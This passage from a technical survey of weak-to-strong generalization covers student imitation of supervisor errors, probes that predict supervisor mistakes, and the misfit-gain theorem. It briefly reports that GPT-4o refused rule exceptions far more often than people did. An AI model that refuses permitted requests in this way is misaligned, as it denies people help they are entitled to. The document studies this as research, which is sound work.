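student: 1 + m(η_u − η_ℓ)²

where p is one more than the number of background features the supervisor uses, and m measures how far apart the two groups are in those features compared with the noise.

With p = 2, m = 20, a supervisor trained with a minority share of 0.4 and a balanced test set, the supervisor's error is 2 + 20 × 0.1² = 2.2. If the student's data also has a minority share of 0.4, the student's error is 1, clearly lower than the supervisor's. If the share is 0.1, the student's error is 1 + 20 × 0.3² = 2.8, which is higher than the supervisor's. More weak labels would not help, because the formula already assumes that the student has as many as it needs.

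The student in this example can't represent the supervisor's background features, so it can't copy how the supervisor's errors vary with them. It learns only their average effect over its own data. That average adds no extra error if the student's data has the same mix of background features as the supervisor's. Otherwise, it becomes a constant distortion that the student learns as part of the task. A supervisor's errors can therefore be harmless on one set of inputs and harmful on another, even with the same student.

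Liu and colleagues tried a remedy for cases where the two mixes differ. After ordinary weak-to-strong training, they retrained the student on the items it was most confident about. They also changed the loss so that labels the student strongly disagreed with counted for less than they do under cross-entropy. Accuracy rose in 67 of 70 combinations of models and data, and the average relative improvement ranged from 4.3% to 11.7% across the four datasets. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, the average relative improvement for the worst-performing group was 21.1%.

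When the supervisor was biased and the student's data was balanced, the selection also tended to remove minority items, which brought the student's data closer to the supervisor's original mix. Part of the benefit therefore came from dropping the items on which the supervisor was least reliable, though no one had to identify those items.

These results concern accuracy, so they don't show whether students followed the background as their supervisors did or simply became worse at minority items. Subtracting the strong ceiling's error agreement on the minority items from the students' would help to distinguish these explanations.

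### Human mistakes and human-like cues

Burns and colleagues stress that their constructed errors are not a forecast of how human supervisors will err. Errors that do little harm, such as random noise, are trivial to find but very unlike human supervisors' errors. The researchers' concern about imitation saliency is that future models will already have the features needed to predict human mistakes, much as the student with the weak label in its prompt had everything it needed to predict its supervisor.

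*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the first part of this concern. The researchers tested ways to get correct answers out of a pretrained model without labels for the task, or with labels only for an easier task. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to identify which of two solutions to a math problem was correct. The researchers picked one of the two solutions at random and changed it or its prompt, so the change carried no information about which solution was correct.

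When a character in the prompt agreed with the chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in the solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a different verb tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement with a person is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense, and so competes more strongly with correctness.

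They found something similar with political statements that had unrelated labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. Even when prompted for factual accuracy, all but one kind of method gave answers that matched political leaning better. Features like these could easily underlie human mistakes, such as the preference for agreement that encourages sycophancy, or a readiness to believe claims from one's own political side.

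If a model already finds such features salient, a few biased labels might be enough to make it rely on them. In these tests the model followed the character's opinion even though no labels rewarded it for doing so. A rater with the same bias would add that reward. This is an inference, because Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training. They also judge salience by how much each feature harms performance, so the experiment does not independently test whether salience caused the harm.

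A rule that isn't salient to a model before training can still be easy to learn from labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a poetry task in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The paper's label-free method did no better than guessing, since nothing in pretraining suggests that poems about the sun are better. But a student with labels could probably learn this rule quickly, as students did with prompt length. A human bias could likewise be easy to copy even if the model had no special representation of it beforehand.

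Experiments that train models on real human judgments have had mixed results. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025), people decided whether to allow an exception to a rule in scenarios about matters such as grocery prices and academic integrity. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o refused exceptions more often than people did, with an average difference in refusal rates of 42.6%. The difference was still 29.3% after fine-tuning on 303 yes-or-no answers per scenario, but it fell to 15.9% when the training data also included people's explanations.

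GPT-4o was certainly trained on a great deal of human text, but it did not imitate people well in this setting even when given a few hundred human answers. This is some evidence that human judgments are not always easy to copy. The result depends on the model, since Gemini 2.5 Flash came closer to people's decisions with the same kind of yes-or-no labels. Refusal rates are also a coarse measure, because a model can refuse as often as people do but in different cases. The decisions also were not mistakes, because the scenarios have no answer key.

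Given the gain from explanations, written feedback from people supervising AI systems could make their errors more predictable to the student than the bare labels used in weak-to-strong experiments do. An explanation may reveal the reasoning behind a person's decision, including any faulty reasoning, whereas a label gives only the decision.

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) includes real human mistakes, made by people labelling data under time limits. The researchers fine-tuned a model on unreliable examples, then tried two ways of using further, equally unreliable feedback. Training the model directly on people's preferences between answers added little or nothing. Using the feedback to correct the training data improved the model, including when the errors came from the time-limited human workers.

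Imperfect feedback could therefore correct at least some of those human errors. This doesn't show how many of them the first model had learned to repeat, or whether a larger model would have repeated more. People under time pressure may also make many careless slips, which are closer to random noise than a careful expert's misunderstandings are.

No published experiment appears to have measured error agreement with human supervisors across student sizes, which a direct test of imitation saliency requires. One suitable task, from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, is inferring a blogger's gender from a post. Estimated human accuracy is 60%, while the paper's label-free method reached 80%, the same as training on correct labels. Researchers could train students of several sizes on people's guesses, and train copies of each on a small model's labels with the same 60% accuracy. People's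 wrong guesses probably follow stereotypes that a language model knows well. If so, error agreement, after subtracting the strong ceiling's, should be higher for students trained on the human labels, and it might rise with student size, whereas OpenAI saw it fall.

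## Probes that predict when the supervisor is wrong

When researchers construct a supervisor's errors, they know what rule, if any, a student could learn from them, but they don't have this knowledge about a real supervisor's errors. One way to search for a rule is to fit a small classifier, or probe, to a model's activations. If the probe can predict where the supervisor goes wrong, the activations contain some information about the errors, but this doesn't show whether a student could use that information to copy them.

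### Label probes and error probes

A label probe predicts the weak label, while an error probe predicts whether the weak label is wrong. An error probe can use the student's activations or the supervisor's.

| Probe | Activations | Prediction | Correct labels needed for fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label probe | Student's | The weak label | No |
| Error probe on the student | Student's | Whether the weak label is wrong | Yes |
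| Error probe on the supervisor | Supervisor's | Whether the weak label is wrong | Yes |

Probes on the student are more relevant to imitation, because the student has no access to the supervisor's activations. Probes on the supervisor are more useful for deciding which weak labels to discard.

The simplest score for a label probe is how often it matches the weak labels on held-out items, but this score mostly reflects the labels the supervisor got right. If the supervisor is right on 80% of items, a probe that always gives the true answer matches 80% of the labels without predicting any errors. The probe's error agreement is more informative, but calculating it requires correct labels for the test items.

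The usual score for an error probe is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It is the probability that the probe gives a higher error score to a randomly chosen wrong label than to a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC is less misleading than accuracy when errors are rare. If 90% of the weak labels are right, a probe that classifies every label as right has 90% accuracy but an AUC of 0.5.

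Researchers who use a probe to filter weak labels also report purity, the share of kept labels that are correct. Purity depends on the supervisor's accuracy and the number of labels kept, as well as on the probe.

A label probe and an error probe on the same activations can give very different results. Suppose a supervisor reverses the true answer on long items. An error probe only has to detect length, which is easy, but a label probe has to detect both length and the true answer, then reverse the answer when the item is long. A linear label probe can't do this by adding separate signals for length and truth. It would probably predict the true answer and miss every error, even though a fine-tuned student can learn the rule.

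### EleutherAI's label probes

EleutherAI fitted two label probes to activations from layer 16 of 32 in the pretrained Llama 3 8B, before it had trained on any weak labels. The supervisor was Qwen1.5 0.5B. One probe was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts an item's label from the weak labels of the 50 training items with the most similar activations. The other was logistic regression, a linear classifier, with a penalty on large weights.

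The probes were meant to give better answers than the weak labels, not to measure how predictable the errors were. Averaging over 50 neighbours or penalising large weights makes it harder for a probe to fit isolated errors. Its predictions should then depend more on whatever is most prominent in the student's activations, which might be the intended task.

EleutherAI tried the probes in three ways on 21 datasets:

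- They used the probe's predictions directly as answers to the test items.
- They dropped the training items on which the probe disagreed most with the weak label, usually 10% of them, and trained the student on the rest.
- They replaced the weak labels with the probe's predictions and trained the student on those.

All three performed poorly compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training, although the probes occasionally beat the student on a dataset. Results got steadily worse on most datasets as the number of neighbours rose above 50, and the middle layers were only slightly better than early or late ones. Using the trained student instead of a probe to relabel its own training data, twice in a row, didn't consistently improve results either.

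Filtering by disagreement helps only if the probe disagrees with the supervisor mainly where the supervisor is wrong. Suppose 200 of 1,000 weak labels are wrong and the filter drops 100 items. If all 100 have wrong labels, the error rate falls from 20% to 11%. If only 40 do, the rate falls to about 18% and the student loses 60 correct labels. A probe that has learned a systematic error will agree with the supervisor on it, so the filter will keep the errors the student could most easily copy.

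That may explain the poor results, but the probes may also have been bad at the tasks. EleutherAI scored the probes against the correct labels and did not report how often they matched the supervisor's wrong labels. So although the experiments are good evidence that these probes are a poor substitute for fine-tuning, we can't infer much from them about whether Llama could predict Qwen's errors.

### Error probes on the supervisor

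Error probes on the supervisor have produced much better results. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small neural network on the supervisor's last-layer activations at the final token of its answer to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. They then trained the student only on the weak labels with the highest estimates.

| Task | Supervisor | AUC | Purity |
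|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Math (OMNI-MATH) | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Math (MATH) | Gemma3-1B | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The two math probes have nearly the same AUC but very different purity, so low purity may mean that the supervisor got few problems right rather than that the probe is bad.

The probe needs correct labels, which would not exist for the target task in a real application. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore fitted it on one dataset and applied it to others. For general knowledge, they fitted it on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and applied it to five other multiple-choice datasets. Such transfer worked well, but the probes did worse when the task format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess.

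The AUC for general knowledge averaged 0.92, but it was above 0.99 on three of the five datasets, 0.85 on another and 0.76 on SocialIQA, which has questions about social situations. The near-perfect values are surprising for a supervisor that averaged only 52.6% on the test questions. The probe's scores come from the datasets' public training questions, some of which the supervisor may have seen in pretraining. Uzunoğlu and colleagues ran their later analyses on chess to avoid such contamination.

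Filtering usually made the students more accurate. The next table shows their accuracy after training on randomly chosen weak labels, on filtered weak labels, and on the same number of correct labels.

| Student and task | Random weak labels | Filtered weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B, general knowledge | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, general knowledge | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
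| Qwen3-8B, competition math | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| OLMo2-13B, chess | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, chess | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

The filter changes which items the student sees as well as removing errors, so the comparison doesn't show that the students given random weak labels had been copying those errors. In chess, the filter tended to keep easier puzzles when Qwen3-0.6B was the supervisor. OLMo2-13B did much worse with filtered labels than with correct labels for randomly chosen puzzles, but Qwen3-14B did better with the filtered labels.

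Two further chess experiments with Qwen3-14B help explain this. When the researchers kept the filtered puzzles but corrected the remaining wrong labels, accuracy was 43.6%, almost the same as with the wrong labels, so most of the advantage over 39.9% came from the choice of puzzles. When they instead picked random puzzles with the same spread of difficulty, without filtering for correctness, accuracy was 35.9%, which suggests that easier puzzles alone were not enough to produce the advantage, at least for the larger students.

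The probe's performance also depends on which token's activations it reads. In a separate chess test, the AUC was 0.96 at the last token of the supervisor's answer but 0.74 at the last token of the question, so much of what the probe detects appears only once the supervisor has chosen a move. A student that has to predict the weak label for a new puzzle sees only the question, so 0.74 is a better indication of how well it could predict.

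### The same AUC with and without imitable errors

Even if a probe that sees only the question predicts the supervisor's errors with a high AUC, a student may not be able to copy those errors. Suppose 60% of the items on a yes-or-no task are easy and the supervisor always labels them correctly. It guesses on the other 40% and gets half of them wrong, so 20% of all its labels are wrong.

Now take an error probe that detects only whether an item is hard. Every wrong label is on a hard item and gets a high score. Of the right labels, three-quarters (60 out of 80) are on easy items and get a low score, while the rest are on hard items and tie with the wrong ones. The AUC is

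0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875

This is in the range that Uzunoğlu and colleagues report. The probe would make an excellent filter, since keeping only the easy items would give a purity of 1. But no single error can be predicted, because each label on a hard item is as likely to be right as wrong.

If the supervisor mislabels exactly the longest 20% of items, a probe that detects length predicts the mistakes with an AUC of 1, and a student can copy every error.

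The AUC can also be the same in both kinds of case. Suppose the supervisor mislabels the longest 15% of items, plus another 5% of all items chosen at random from the rest. A probe that flags the longest 15% catches three-quarters of the errors with no false alarms. Its AUC is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875, the same as in the hardness example, but here the student can copy three-quarters of the errors.

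The difference lies in q, the probability that a weak label is wrong given what the student can extract from the input. Copying an error pays only where q is above one half, and it then raises the chance of matching the weak label from 1 − q to q, an improvement of 2q − 1. The most that a student can gain in agreement by copying errors is therefore

average over all items of max(0, 2q − 1)

| Supervisor's errors | AUC | Possible gain from copying | Errors a student could copy |
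|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses on the hard 40% | 0.875 | 0 points | None |
| Longest 15%, plus 5% at random | 0.875 | 15 points | 75% |
| Longest 20% | 1 | 20 points | 100% |

An error probe can estimate this gain if it takes only the question as input and outputs well-calibrated probabilities. Reporting the estimate next to the AUC would make it much easier to relate probe results to imitation.

Knowing which items are hard still helps the student reduce its training loss, because it can give probabilities closer to 0.5 on them. This makes the student less confident on those items but doesn't teach it to prefer the supervisor's wrong answers.

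### Predicting a weaker model's mistakes

A strong model can often recognise a weaker model's mistakes simply because it can answer the questions correctly itself. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to judge whether another model's answers to MMLU questions were correct. When the answers came from Gemma3-4B, a second copy of Gemma3-4B judged 68.7% of them correctly, compared with 81.7% for Gemma3-12B and 83.1% for Gemma3-27B.

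Larger models seemed better at predicting a small model's errors when they could see its answers. In a comparison of two large models, the stronger judge's advantage nearly disappeared when the answers were hidden. Qwen2.5-72B, the better of the two on MMLU, predicted Llama3-70B's correctness with an AUC of 0.875 when it saw Llama's answers, compared with 0.788 for Llama itself. When neither saw the answers, the AUCs were 0.753 and 0.747.

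A student imitating its supervisor on new items has to predict the weak label before seeing it. This requires simulating the supervisor, which is a different ability from judging answers the supervisor has already given. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes a method that uses only the second ability. It flags an answer as doubtful if a second model assigns it a low probability, which requires no correct labels and no knowledge of how the first model tends to go wrong.

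In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) came closer to the measurement needed here. They fitted probes to one model's activations at the end of a question, before any answer, to predict whether a different model would answer correctly. The main models were Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and the questions covered factual knowledge and math. In most cases, these probes predicted a model's mistakes about as well as probes fitted to that model's own activations.

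Much of this success came from the same questions being easy or hard for both models. The models were both right or both wrong on roughly three-quarters or more of the questions, so a probe that detected whether its own model would fail was usually right about the other model too. The researchers therefore also tested the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. In the factual tasks, their reported differences imply that the best probe on another model then had an AUC of roughly 0.5. Probes on the target model's own activations scored about 0.02 higher on average in those tasks, but had no advantage in math.

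Imitation does most harm where the supervisor is wrong and the student would otherwise be right, so questions on which the models disagree are especially relevant. An AUC near 0.5 means the probe could not predict which of the two models would fail. This suggests that a model's activations contain much information about which questions are hard for models in general, but little about another model's particular mistakes. The comparison used models of similar size that had not trained on each other's answers, so a much larger student might do better.

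Other evidence suggests that simulating a weaker solver is difficult. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports that capable models prompted to act as less proficient students still solved problems that such students would get wrong. However, prompting is a weaker test than training on thousands of weak labels, and the models were imitating human students.

### Controls for what a probe has learned

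A probe with enough capacity may learn to do a task itself instead of reading an answer the model has already worked out. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) checked for this with three-digit addition in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*. Their probes were more than 90% accurate on balanced data at predicting whether the first digit of Gemma 2 2B's answer was right. The probes also recovered the correct digit, even when the model gave a wrong one.

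The probes do not appear to have recovered the correct digit by reading the two numbers and adding them. Sun and colleagues tested this and found that a probe could read the numbers accurately at layer 5, but probes could recover the sum only in much later layers. If the probes had been doing the addition, they should have succeeded as soon as the numbers were available.

Probe capacity is a particular problem when comparing students of different sizes. A larger model usually has more activations per token, so a linear probe on it has more adjustable weights. One remedy is to compress every model's activations to the same number of dimensions. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that this did little harm to the probe's performance on their chess data, where the AUC was 0.87 with 16 dimensions, 0.93 with 256 and 0.91 with all 1,024. Another remedy is to repeat the experiment with probes of several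 sizes, as *What are They Thinking?* (2026) does for probes that detect concepts in language models.

As a second control, the researcher randomly shuffles the "right" and "wrong" labels among the training items and fits the probe again. Its AUC on held-out items with their true labels should be about 0.5. A consistently higher AUC suggests a fault in the procedure, such as using the test items to choose the best of many layers.

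Beating shuffled labels is weak evidence that a probe works. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a correctness probe transferred between models was 66% accurate, compared with 55% for shuffled labels. Always guessing the more common class was 62.9% accurate, so the probe improved on that by only about 3 points.

The most important control is a predictor that uses only simple features of the question, such as its length, topic or estimated difficulty. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) found that, on one set of factual questions, Llama-3-8B got nearly everything right in some domains and nearly everything wrong in others. A probe can do well on such data by recognising the domain. The question's format can also be a shortcut, because guessing is right half the time on a question with two options but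 almost never on an open question.

Seo and colleagues propose subtracting the performance achievable from question features alone and attributing only the remainder to the model's own state. The comparison should include strong text-only predictors as well as simple ones. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a probe that predicted whether an answer would be correct before the model had stated it, with an AUC of 0.758. Across different questions, however, the activations did not beat every predictor that used only the visible text.

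This subtraction only partly shows whether a student will imitate the errors. If length alone predicts the errors as well as the student's activations do, the probe has found nothing beyond length, but the errors may still be easy to copy, as they are when they follow a length rule. Subtracting the length baseline would then discount the errors a student is most likely to learn. Difficulty is different because it usually indicates where errors are common, but not that the wrong label is more likely than the right one. Researchers should therefore estimate the possible gain from copying for each baseline, as well as comparing AUCs.

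### The missing measurement across student sizes

No published study appears to have measured how well a fixed weak supervisor's errors can be predicted from the activations of larger and larger students, either before or after weak-to-strong training. Ashuach and colleagues added one larger model, Qwen-3-32B, but reported only how a model's own probe compared with the best probe on any other model, so their results don't show the effect of size.

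Some related studies predict a model's own errors rather than a supervisor's. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) reports that probes for a model's mistakes in calling software tools had an AUC about 0.06 higher in 70-billion-parameter models than in models of about 8 billion. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a strong student to predict which questions it can answer itself, then uses weak labels only for the others. Neither study shows whether a larger model is better at predicting a smaller one's errors.

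The experiment would not be difficult for researchers who already train students and strong ceilings. They would fix one supervisor and one set of weak labels, then use student models of several sizes from the same family. For each size, they would save the activations at the last token of every question from the pretrained model, the student trained on weak labels, and the strong ceiling.

They would then fit a label probe and an error probe to each version, using the same number of dimensions and the same labelled examples throughout. They would score the probes on held-out items by AUC, error agreement and the estimated gain from copying. Scoring them separately on items that the ceiling gets right would also be useful, because a supervisor error that the student repeats there is less likely to be one it would have made anyway.

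If larger pretrained models better represent how small models go wrong, their error probes should improve with size by more than difficulty and length can explain. That would be surprising given OpenAI's finding that larger students repeat fewer errors, and would suggest that larger students have the information but don't use it. If the probes improve only after training on weak labels, not correct ones, the student has learned about its supervisor's errors during training. Repeating the experiment with labels from people would test imitation saliency more directly.

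### Information that the student has but does not use

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information, but not that the model uses it to choose an answer. In the arithmetic experiment, for example, a probe could recover the correct digit even when Gemma answered wrongly.

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe finds by removing that information and checking whether the model's answers change. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, removing the part of the activations associated with correctness changed only 1.5% of the models' predictions. This result is inconclusive because the probe was barely better than always guessing the most common class, and the relevant signal may have been in individual components that the removal missed. To run a similar test on a weak-to-strong student, researchers would remove the direction that an error probe relies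 on and check whether error agreement falls while accuracy on other items stays the same.

A simpler test, which needs no intervention, would be to fit an error probe to the pretrained student, rank the supervisor's errors by how well the probe predicts them, and see which ones the student repeats after training. Suppose the trained student repeats 70 of the 100 most predictable errors and the ceiling repeats 30, while for the 100 least predictable errors the counts are 35 and 25. The student's excess over the ceiling would be 40 errors in the first group and 10 in the second, which would be good evidence that students copy the errors they can predict.

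A student may still learn the supervisor's errors even if a probe fails to predict them. Fine-tuning changes the student's activations, so the student can learn a pattern that no probe could find in the pretrained model. It can also combine signals in ways that a linear probe cannot, such as reversing its answer on long items.

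## Student–supervisor misfit and the theorem linking it to accuracy gains

Misfit is the student's remaining loss against the weak labels after training. Researchers can calculate it by running the trained student and its supervisor on new items and comparing their outputs, so it doesn't require correct labels, as error agreement and error probes do.

A low misfit means that the student's predictions ended up close to its supervisor's. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) proved that, under certain conditions, the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit. A high misfit can therefore mean that the student improved on its supervisor rather than that training failed.

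### The theorem for squared loss

The theorem applies to tasks in which models predict a number, such as the score of an essay. Let T be the true answers, W the supervisor's predictions and S the student's predictions after training. Let d(A, B) be the squared difference between A and B, averaged over items. Then

d(S, T) ≤ d(W, T) − d(S, W)

In words, student error is at most supervisor error minus misfit.

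Charikar and colleagues assume that the student keeps its pretrained representation fixed and learns only a function on top of it, typically a linear layer. Let V be the set of all predictors the student could become in this way. The theorem has three conditions:

- V contains the true answers T, so the student could represent the task perfectly.
- V is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two predictors in V is also in V.
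- S is the true minimiser, the predictor in V with the lowest possible misfit over the whole data distribution.

The theorem requires nothing of the supervisor, whose predictions can lie inside or outside V.

### The proof

In the proof, each predictor is a point in space, and d is the squared distance between two points. Training finds the point in V closest to W, called the projection of W onto V.

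1. Draw a line from S to T. Both points are in V and V is convex, so the whole line is in V. Move a small fraction t along it, to the point S + t(T − S).
2. The squared distance from this new point to W is d(S, W) − 2t·E[(W − S)(T − S)] + t²·d(S, T), where E is the average over items.
3. S is the closest point in V to W, so this distance can't be less than d(S, W). It follows that 2·E[(W − S)(T − S)] ≤ t·d(S, T).
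4. This is true however small t is, so E[(W − S)(T − S)] can't be positive. Geometrically, the triangle with corners W, S and T has an angle of at least 90 degrees at S.
5. Expanding the supervisor's error gives d(W, T) = d(S, W) + d(S, T) − 2·E[(W − S)(T − S)]. The last term can only add to the total, so d(W, T) ≥ d(S, W) + d(S, T), which rearranges to the theorem.

If the student learns an unrestricted linear layer, V is flat and the line from T through S continues beyond S. The argument then works in both directions, so the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the gain equals the misfit.

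### A worked case

Suppose u and v are two uncorrelated features of the input, each with an average square of 1. The student can use u but not v. The true answer is 3u and the supervisor predicts 5u + v, so its error is 2u + v. This error has a component of 2 inside the student's function space and a component of 1 outside it.

- The supervisor's error is 2² + 1² = 5.
- The student's best fit to the weak labels is 5u, which leaves a misfit of 1² = 1.
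- The student's error is 2² = 4.

The student copies the part of the mistake that it can predict and leaves out the rest. If the supervisor instead predicted 4u + 2v, its error would still be 5, but the misfit would be 4 and the student's error would be 1. The two supervisors are equally accurate, but misfit shows which one has errors that this student can copy.

### How each assumption can fail

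If the student can't represent the task, all of its misfit can be lost accuracy. Suppose the true answer is 3u + 2v and the supervisor gets it exactly right. The student can't use v, so it learns 3u. Its misfit and error are both 4, while the supervisor's error is 0.

Charikar and colleagues produced this failure by having a better model supervise a worse one. Misfit then matched the loss in accuracy instead of the gain, so the plots of gain against misfit were mirror images of the originals. The same thing happened when they kept the original roles but gave both models much less pretraining data. The larger network, the intended student, then learned a worse representation than the smaller one, and misfit alone would not have shown that it was the weaker model.

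Now suppose the student can only predict 0 for every item or 5 for every item, so V is not convex. The truth is always 0 and the supervisor always predicts 3. The student chooses 5 because it is closer to 3, so its misfit is 4 and its error is 25, compared with the supervisor's 9. This exceeds the theorem's bound of 9 − 4 = 5. A student that could also predict any value between 0 and 5 would have chosen 3, with a misfit of 0 and an error of 9.

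Fully fine-tuned neural networks don't generally form a convex set, because one network may be unable to reproduce the average of two others. Charikar and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem by adding a nonlinear function after the linear layer. In their synthetic data, gain still followed misfit closely for all three functions they tried.

The remaining assumption fails when the student stops training early. In the worked case, suppose the student starts at a prediction of 0 and moves gradually toward its best fit of 5u:

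| Student's prediction | Misfit | Student error | Gain over supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 9 | −4 |
| u | 17 | 4 | 1 |
| 2u | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| 3u | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 4u | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 5u | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Misfit falls throughout training, while the gain rises and then falls. The student has the same gain at u as at 5u, although its misfit falls from 17 to 1. Most of the misfit of 17 is underfitting. The theorem applies only to the last row, so it gives no reason to count that underfitting as gain.

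Stopping early can still help, as it does at 3u. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyses an infinitely wide student that improves on its teacher when stopped early, because it learns parts of the task before it fits the teacher's noise. However, if part of the task is beyond the teacher's capacity, no stopping time reduces the error by more than a constant factor. The benefit depends on when training stops, so a high misfit is not evidence that the student has improved on its teacher.

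### Finite data and an imperfect student

Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for a student that can only approximate the task and sees a limited number of weak labels. Let ε be the error of the best predictor in V, n the number of weak labels, and C a measure of how complex V is. If all predictions are bounded, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

d(S, T) ≤ d(W, T) − d(S, W) + O(√ε) + O((C/n)^(1/4)) + O((log(1/δ)/n)^(1/4))

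The O notation hides constant factors. The first extra term allows for the student's imperfect representation and the other two for limited data.

These terms can be large compared with the misfit. Because of the fourth root, halving the data terms takes 16 times as many weak labels. The first term remains even with unlimited data. One part of it in the proof is 2√(ε × supervisor error), which is 0.2 if the supervisor's error is 1 and ε is 0.01. The theorem would then not guarantee any gain for a misfit below 0.2, even though the best possible student's error is a hundredth of the supervisor's.

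### Experiments with numerical predictions

In the synthetic experiments, a randomly generated five-layer network defined the true representation. The supervisor's representation was a two-layer network and the student's was an eight-layer one, both pretrained on ten tasks with 2,000 examples each. On 100 new tasks, the researchers trained only linear layers. The gain almost exactly equaled the misfit, as geometry predicts for a linear layer, so the experiment mainly shows that the other assumptions held well enough in this setting.

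Charikar and colleagues also tested three datasets of molecular properties: ESOL, FreeSolv and Lipop. The student was MolBERT, a 12-layer model pretrained on molecules for 100 epochs. The supervisors were two-layer models of different widths, pretrained for only two epochs. Further tests used English learners' essays, with a 110-million-parameter BERT model as the student, and French reviews of public services. The researchers report that the accuracy gain tracked misfit in all of these tests.

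Their tables for the molecular data show a looser match. They list supervisor error minus misfit, which should be an upper limit on student error, for eight supervisors on each dataset. The student's actual error exceeded this limit in all 24 cases, so misfit overstated the gain. The excess was 0.04 to 0.17 on Lipop, but 1.1 to 3.4 on ESOL and 0.1 to 6.5 on FreeSolv. Some limits were negative, which is impossible for a squared error. Charikar and colleagues take this as a sign that the extra terms were not negligible.

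Misfit was more useful for choosing between students. The researchers picked the student with the lowest value of supervisor error minus misfit:

| Dataset | Lowest supervisor error minus misfit | That student's actual error | Lowest actual error of any student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 0.90 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| ESOL | −0.89 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| FreeSolv | −0.16 | 5.00 | 3.84 |

The rule found the best student on two of the three datasets. But it requires the supervisor's true error, so it loses misfit's main advantage of not needing correct labels.

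### From numbers to classes

The squared-loss theorem doesn't extend to counts of right and wrong answers. If both models answer only 0 or 1, misfit is simply the share of items on which they disagree. On a two-answer task, each disagreement is either a correction of the supervisor's mistake or a fresh error:

misfit = corrections + fresh errors

gain = corrections − fresh errors

The larger student in the earlier invented example made 180 corrections and 42 new errors on 1,000 items. Its misfit was 22.2 percentage points, but its accuracy gain was only 13.8 points. The convexity assumption fails here because averaging a "yes" and a "no" gives 0.5, which isn't an allowed answer.

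Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, instead compare the models' probabilities. Their proof uses Bregman divergences, a family of loss functions that includes squared loss. To construct one, take a convex (upward-curving) function φ and draw its tangent at y. The divergence D(x, y) is the vertical gap between the curve and the tangent at x:

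D(x, y) = φ(x) − φ(y) − φ′(y)(x − y)

With φ(x) = x², this is (x − y)². With φ(p) = p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two yes-or-no probabilities:

KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

When the true answers are fixed, cross-entropy and KL divergence from the truth differ only by a constant, so reducing one reduces the other by the same amount.

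Every Bregman divergence has its own version of the projection argument. If S is the point in a convex set V that minimises D(S, W), and V contains T, then

D(T, S) ≤ D(T, W) − D(S, W)

The order of the arguments matters because KL divergence is not symmetric. For example, KL(0.9, 0.5) is 0.37, while KL(0.5, 0.9) is 0.51. The theorem defines the student's error as D(T, S), with the truth first, as in ordinary evaluation, and the misfit as D(S, W), with the student first. Ordinary training minimises D(W, S), with the supervisor's labels first, so the theorem requires training in the reverse direction.

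Suppose the true probability of "yes" is 0.8 for every item in a group. The supervisor gives 0.9 for half of the items and 0.5 for the rest, so its average KL error is 0.119. The student can't distinguish the two halves, so it has to give every item the same probability.

| Training | Student's probability | Student error | Gain | Misfit in the direction trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse, KL(student, supervisor) | 0.75 | 0.007 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
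| Ordinary, KL(supervisor, student) | 0.70 | 0.026 | 0.093 | 0.102 |

The student's gain over the supervisor equals the misfit between them under reverse training, as the theorem requires. With ordinary training, the student still improves, but by less than the misfit.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, independently proved the same inequality for reverse KL divergence. In synthetic tests, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) found that gain was close to misfit in both directions. For ordinary training, however, it also reversed the order when measuring each model's error, putting the model first and the truth second, which is not the loss researchers normally use to evaluate a classifier.

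### A mixture of k heads

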